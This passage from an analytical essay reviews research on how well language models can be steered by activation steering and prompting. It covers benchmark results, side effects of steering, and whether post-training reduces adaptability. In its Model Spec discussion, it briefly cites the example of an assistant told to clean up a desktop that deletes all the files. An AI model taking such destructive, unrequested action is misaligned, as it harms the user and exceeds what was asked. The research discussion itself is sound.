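On AxBench, a benchmark that asks models to work 500 concepts into their answers, A-PSR scored 1.120 out of 2 with Gemma 2 9B, and prompting scored 1.075. With the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.871 and 0.731, although A-PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. Heyman and Vandeputte tested three personality traits, comparing the methods at the same level of coherence. All three models expressed the traits more strongly with A-PSR than with prompting, by 0.7, 1.0 and 12.3 points out of 100.

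Prompting still worked better on many precise instructions. On formatting instructions from IFEval, Gemma 2 9B complied 85.7% of the time when the prompt contained the instruction and at most 71.9% with A-PSR alone. Some of these instructions include a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single steering vector can't convey. With those instructions excluded, the best version of A-PSR beat prompting on three of four models.

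### What steering does to other abilities

AxBench checks only whether an answer expresses the concept, stays relevant and is fluent. SteerScope, the evaluation suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), compares 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, again with 500 concepts. Besides relevance and fluency, it measures knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, and how often a model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones.

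That makes eleven measures of damage. For each one, the researchers divide the drop from the unsteered model's score by the range of the scale, and then they average the results. A composite of 0.10 means that the measures worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

On either model, any activation method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage. At its best overall setting on the 9B model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a composite of 0.12. Other methods also tended to do more damage as their strength increased. These findings are compatible with the AxBench results. A-PSR has a stronger effect than a carefully written prompt, but SteerScope shows that the stronger effect comes with more damage, which AxBench only partly measures.

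The next table covers a smaller test on the 9B model with 50 concepts and English questions. All figures are changes on scales from 0 to 2. A language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, while the fixed prompt used the same sentence every time.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
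| Fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

The two prompts gave quite different results. The fixed prompt told the model to bring in the concept even if the answer then made no sense. It had the strongest effect in the table but made the answers much less relevant, so prompts can have heavy side effects too. A-PSR was nearly as strong and kept its answers much more relevant.

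Some of the damage comes from the task. Working an arbitrary concept into an unrelated answer is bound to make the answer less relevant, and the instructions for generating the training examples put the concept ahead of coherence. The side effects might be smaller for a request that fits the text much better, such as making an email friendlier, but SteerScope doesn't test this. SteerScope and SteerEval both treat stronger expression as better, so neither measures whether a request for a little friendliness produces only a little.

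The ranking depends on how much weight each kind of damage gets. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of the draws for each model no method beat prompting on both effect and damage. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities should therefore check those directly.

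Side effects also grew when methods trained on English examples were tested on questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With most methods, the 2B model expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods that worked well enough to compare reduced relevance more than they had in English. The loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 with DiffMean, and from 0.11 to 0.20 even with the prompts written for each concept.

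Developers can combine the two approaches. When Heyman and Vandeputte combined a prompt with a version of their method that acts on one layer, Gemma 2 9B's compliance with formatting instructions rose from 85.7% to 93.1%, while its coherence score fell slightly, from 94.8 to 94.6 out of 100. Mistral 7B's compliance rose more, from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5. SteerScope didn't include such combinations, so their effect on knowledge, mathematics or safety is still unknown.

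## Do these failures show that current alignment methods are insufficient?

Chang and colleagues conclude that "existing alignment strategies may be insufficient" to make models steerable. That could mean at least three things. The mildest is that current models aren't steerable enough. A stronger one is that alignment methods, as developers now apply them, don't give users enough control. The strongest is that these methods can't succeed however developers apply them. Chang and colleagues come closest to this when they write that steerability "may be a fundamental challenge for LLM alignment". But they also call reinforcement learning a promising partial solution, so they probably don't think the task is hopeless.

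They don't set out their argument in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The scores reflect what users want.
2. Strong models score badly.
3. The remedies that researchers have tested represent current alignment methods.
4. Broad user control requires attributes that can move independently.

### How low could the error go?

A high steering error shows a flaw in the model only if a better rewrite was possible. Chang and colleagues assume that every goal is feasible, but they had no human writers attempt the same requests, so we don't know the lowest achievable error. If skilled editors had a median error of 0.35, GPT-4.1's 0.429 would be reasonable for a hard, vaguely worded task, but if their median were 0.1, most of GPT-4.1's error would come from the model rather than the task.

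Best-of-N sampling gives part of the answer. Each sampled rewrite is a real text, so the lowest possible error for a request is at most the error of the best sample. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, so the lowest possible median is at most 0.404. This bound is weak and shows only that about 0.025 of GPT-4.1's error was avoidable.

The simpler test with two attributes gives a tighter bound. Training cut the mean error by 60%, so at least that share of the untrained model's error was avoidable. But each request in that test involved only one change, which is easier than making three at once. Neither bound shows whether the remaining error was avoidable, because failing to find a better text doesn't prove that none exists.

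In the tests by Vafa and colleagues, every goal was achievable by design, yet people seldom got results that satisfied the raters. Because the raters were human, the finding also doesn't depend on formulas that count syllables or pronouns. It is the best evidence that impossible requests and crude formulas don't fully explain steering failures. But the tests covered image generators and language models from 2024, and they didn't separate changes of the wrong size from side effects.

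No one has asked users to rate the rewrites in the probe. One study could settle both matters by having editors rewrite the same texts from the same instructions and asking users to rate the editors' and models' versions without knowing which was which. The editors' scores would show what is achievable, and the users' ratings would show whether a lower steering error means a better result.

### What newer models do

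The newest models in the rewriting study date from April 2025. No steering-error scores appear to have been published for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other leading model of late 2026, so their performance on this measure is unknown.

The closest evidence comes from *Voice Under Revision* (March 2026), for which van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One prompt asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, another to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and a third just to rewrite it. Van Nuenen compared the 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

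Each of the 13 markers moved in the same direction in all three models. The rewritten stories had fewer first-person pronouns and function words (such as "the" and "of"), longer words and a more varied vocabulary. The average shift ranged from 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations across the models. Making the sampling more or less random hardly affected the pattern.

Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the shifts by 32% but did not change their direction. The instruction was fairly good at preventing additions, such as dramatic phrasing, but worse at preventing removals, so contractions and first-person pronouns still tended to disappear.

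These results don't measure steering error, because the prompts set no numerical target. Someone who asks for an improved story presumably wants some changes, and a human editor might also cut repetition. But when the prompt asks the model to keep the author's voice, the model has good reason to leave "I" and "didn't" alone, so the shifts that remain look like side effects. They also resemble the drift towards formality in the 2025 rewriting results.

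Newer models can reach some styles that older ones missed. When models adapted stories for children in a pilot study for *StoryLens* (2026), GPT-5's sentences averaged 6.7 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.7, while the older Claude 3.5's averaged 15.7, which the paper calls adult-like. In the 2025 rewriting test, newer models had improved more on miscalibration than on side effects. If that trend has continued, today's models should be better at judging how much to change but still prone to changing things they weren't asked to change. This is a guess until someone tests them.

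### Do the tested remedies represent current methods?

Chang and colleagues trained one small model on two attributes and directly rewarded low steering error, which ordinary post-training doesn't do. Their experiment therefore represents current practice poorly.

Side effects remained even after training directly on the score, which should have made success easier. This is evidence that current alignment methods are insufficient. However, Chang and colleagues think larger models may gain more from such training. They also warn that adding attributes could create new difficulties. A single experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

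The argument doesn't really depend on this experiment, though, because the models in the main test had already gone through their developers' post-training. Their scores without a remedy are therefore evidence about current alignment methods. The remedies test only whether a later fix can make up for what post-training left undone.

Later fixes have now been tested on more than rewriting. *RealControlBench* (2026) tested activation steering, which controls a model through its internal states, on three models. The tests covered instruction following, tool use, reasoning, reasoning length and safety. No method was consistently best, and prompting remained hard to beat. Some methods strengthened the target behaviour but lowered accuracy or made the model worse at following through in later turns. Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about side effects in two small Gemma models. However,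 activation steering is still experimental, so its weaknesses are weak evidence about the post-training that developers rely on. Some developers may also already reward precise control without saying so publicly.

### Does broad control need independent attributes?

Suppose that whenever a model changes a text's difficulty, it also changes formality by half as much in the same direction, and vice versa. A user wants difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same. The first rewrite gets the difficulty right but raises formality by 0.2. The user asks for less formality, which removes the extra 0.2 but also lowers difficulty by 0.1. Asking for 0.1 more difficulty corrects this and leaves formality only 0.05 too high.

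Each correction halves the error, so the user soon gets an acceptable text even though the model never changes one attribute alone. If changing one attribute shifted the other by the same amount, each correction would undo the last. Broad control therefore requires only that some request, or series of requests, leads to each combination a user might want, even if the attributes aren't independent. Chang and colleagues tested only single requests, although they say their framework extends to conversations.

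Real corrections are less reliable than this. The user has to notice and describe what went wrong, and in the image study by Vafa and colleagues, people's fifth attempts were only modestly better than their first. Models can also mishandle corrections. *ConWriter* (2026) describes a system that checks long stories for inconsistencies and asks the model to repair them. When the system reported many errors, GPT-5 sometimes failed to fix them, or fixed them but missed the required length. The process worked at the system's 3K length setting but not reliably at 6K or 12K.

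Each rewrite can also introduce unrequested changes. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how rewriting alters the certainty of a text, for example by turning a firm statement into "may be". In its tests on chest X-ray reports, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites that a judge model rated neutral fell steadily over successive rewrites, while GPT-5.4 nano's share stayed about the same. A user who keeps adjusting the tone of a medical report could unintentionally change how certain it sounds.

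Revision probably fixes the output of many everyday requests, especially short ones that the user can check quickly. It helps much less when a company generates thousands of letters and sends them without anyone reading them.

Developers also restrict some control on purpose. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published policy for how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults. In the version of 27 October 2025, users or developers can override the defaults but not the rules. OpenAI has since issued other versions, including one in August 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, where the model should put safety boundaries first. OpenAI intends a refusal there to make the model less steerable.

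"Broad user control" therefore can't sensibly mean control over everything. But safety rules don't explain why a model makes a news story more formal when the user asked only for harder words. Deliberate limits account for hardly any of the failures in the rewriting test, which also filtered out refusals. The *Model Spec* even lists a kind of side effect among its risks, with the example of an assistant that is told to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files.

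### Three possible causes

Whether better use of current methods would help depends partly on why models are hard to steer. Post-training may narrow a model's outputs or give it default behavior that instructions don't easily change. The model may reproduce correlations in its training text, such as the one between difficulty and formality. Or the training objective may never have rewarded precise control.

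A standard formula in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows how these causes could work together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises a reward while penalising the model for moving away from its base version, the model before post-training. If training finds the best possible solution, the odds of answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$ are

$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}$$

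Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is larger when the penalty is weaker.

Suppose a user asks for a harder text. Answer $y_1$ is harder and more formal, while $y_2$ is equally hard but keeps the original formality. The base model is three times as likely to produce $y_1$ as $y_2$, because difficulty and formality go together in its training text. If both answers get the same reward, the exponential is 1, so the odds stay at three to one and the correlation remains.

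Suppose raters slightly prefer formal prose, which gives $y_1$ an advantage of 0.5 in reward. With $\beta = 4$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If these are the only two answers, the chance of the formal one rises from 75% to 96%. Training has narrowed the output and made the side effect almost certain. If $y_2$ had the same advantage instead, the chance of the formal answer would have fallen to 29%.

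Real training only approximates this solution, and the numbers are invented. Still, the example suggests that it may be a mistake to look for a single cause. A link can come from the data, persist because nobody penalises it, and grow stronger because raters mildly like the result.

### Models before and after post-training

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Spectrum Tuning*. They assembled more than 90 tasks, many of which require a model to adapt to information in the prompt. In one, the model has to predict a person's answer to a survey question from their answers to other questions, which are given in the prompt. Those answers have to override whatever the model would otherwise predict.

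Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. The researchers tried three prompt formats with each instruction-tuned model and counted only the best result, so an unfamiliar format probably doesn't explain the losses. On tests of general ability with examples in the prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The models could still use examples to work out what a task was, but they became worse at adapting to a particular person or source.

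Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly. On the survey task, Gemma's accuracy fell from 42.1% to 40.4% after tuning. But the average loss implies that the typical probability it assigned to the person's real answer fell from about 22% to 1.7%. The tuned model put nearly all its probability on a single answer, which is a serious fault when the person holds a less common view.

To counter this, Sorensen and colleagues trained the base models on about 38,800 sequences. Each contains a task description followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, and the model is trained to predict only the outputs. It has only the description when it predicts the first output, so it learns to spread its probability over everything the description allows. When it predicts later outputs, it learns to adapt to the earlier ones.

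On new multiple-choice tasks, Spectrum Tuning matched the base model's accuracy in 10 of 15 comparisons, improved it in three and lowered it in two. It had a larger effect on variety. When models received only a description and produced 100 outputs, an average of 36.7 were distinct and valid with Spectrum Tuning, compared with 11.7 with instruction tuning and 5.8 for base models, whose outputs were mostly invalid. Applying Spectrum Tuning to instruction-tuned models gave 33.4, so instruction tuning hadn't permanently destroyed their ability to produce varied, valid outputs.

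Spectrum Tuning doesn't solve the problem of precise control. Its models often missed requirements such as "In five words", and they generally did worse than instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability. They adapt well to examples, but a request such as "a little longer" is an instruction.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of training at which a model's answers lose their variety. They used Olmo 3 7B, whose developer publishes a saved copy from each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

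| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct go through the same three kinds of training with different data. Think's fine-tuning data came from two other models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The largest losses therefore depend on the data as well as the method. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model.

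RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning need not remove much variety. But its stories beat the base model's only about half the time, whereas Think's and Instruct's won more than 97% of comparisons, so the training that reduced variety also improved the stories.

Some of the variety in a model's answers comes from mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also looked at correct answers alone. About 83% of the loss of variety remained on IFEval, but only 38% remained on a programming test.

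A model can give less varied answers without being less steerable. If a prompt states a goal exactly, a model that gives 16 similar answers is perfectly steerable as long as they all meet the goal. Variety matters more when the user relies on choosing among several attempts, because resampling a model that keeps writing the same thing wastes compute.

### Losing a viewpoint and getting it back

Dierking and colleagues tested more directly whether post-training can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. They used everyday dilemmas with two possible answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They tested the copies on new questions, including some about work and family, two subjects left out of the training. A question counted as steerable only if the model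 gave the right answer both when prompted for one side and when prompted for the other.

The models, from the GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 families, started out highly steerable. Supervised fine-tuning soon made them choose the trained side on nearly every question when the prompt didn't specify one, as intended. But as training continued, they also became unable to choose the other side on request, and the final Llama models had almost no steerability left. Direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama had a similar effect. When models answered in their own words, steerability declined later, and some could still argue for a side whose answer they no longer picked.

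Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models were unable to follow the instruction or refused to. They asked the models which answer expressed a given side, without asking them to adopt that side. On most questions where steering failed, the models also failed to identify the answer that expressed the side, which suggests that outright refusal was uncommon.

The researchers then briefly trained the final Llama models on these recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. A model can therefore have a strong default and still take another view when asked. Some of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the recognition and steering prompts.

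The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues say the set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose post-training combines many aims. Their experiment shows that standard methods can reduce steerability and that further training can reverse the loss, but it doesn't establish how much of the loss ordinary post-training causes.

### Weighing the causes

There is good evidence that post-training can make models less adaptable. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after it, and Dierking and colleagues produced the effect themselves. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* also found that its steering method worked best at a higher strength when a task conflicted with being a helpful assistant, which fits the idea of a default that resists instructions. But all three works mostly concern opinions, personas and individual people, so they leave open whether post-training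 also causes a text to become more formal when the user asks only for a change in difficulty.

Correlations in the training text are at least as plausible a cause of that kind of side effect. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from different companies, yet all three shifted personal stories in the same direction. They may have learned this from similar text, or raters at all three companies may have preferred polished prose.

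Running the rewriting probe on a base model and each of its post-trained versions would help separate these causes. Base models follow instructions poorly, so the prompt would need examples of successful rewrites. If the base model already linked difficulty and formality as strongly as the final model, post-training almost certainly didn't create the link. Olmo 3's published stages would make this test practical, but nobody seems to have run it.

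The training experiment by Chang and colleagues supports the third explanation, that the objective never rewarded precise control. But rewarding precise control helped far more with miscalibration than with side effects, so the missing reward is a better explanation for miscalibration.

### How strong a conclusion does the evidence support?

There is good evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 weren't steerable enough for users who needed specific results without several attempts. Given the rewrites from March 2026, the same is probably true of some tasks today, but the size of the problem in the latest models is unknown. How steerable a model needs to be also depends on the use, since a person editing one email can put up with errors that would ruin an automated mailing.

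The evidence reasonably supports the claim that current methods, as developers apply them, fall short, which is also the most natural reading of "may be insufficient". Post-trained models have failed a wide range of steering tests, and the comparisons with base models suggest that post-training sometimes makes models worse at adapting. Ziems and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should consider users' goals at every stage of development instead of leaving them to a cursory post-training stage.

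Nothing so far shows that current alignment methods can't succeed. Chang and colleagues reduced steering error with reinforcement learning, Dierking and colleagues restored lost steerability with a little supervised fine-tuning, and Sorensen and colleagues recovered variety by choosing different training data. All three worked within the usual methods, changing what the models were trained on or rewarded for. Sorensen and colleagues do raise the possibility that giving the single best chat answer and covering a wide range of answers conflict so deeply that users will need separate models.

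To make a convincing case for the strongest claim, researchers would have to train large models on many attributes at once, using varied wording and goals that skilled editors had shown to be achievable, and still find large errors.
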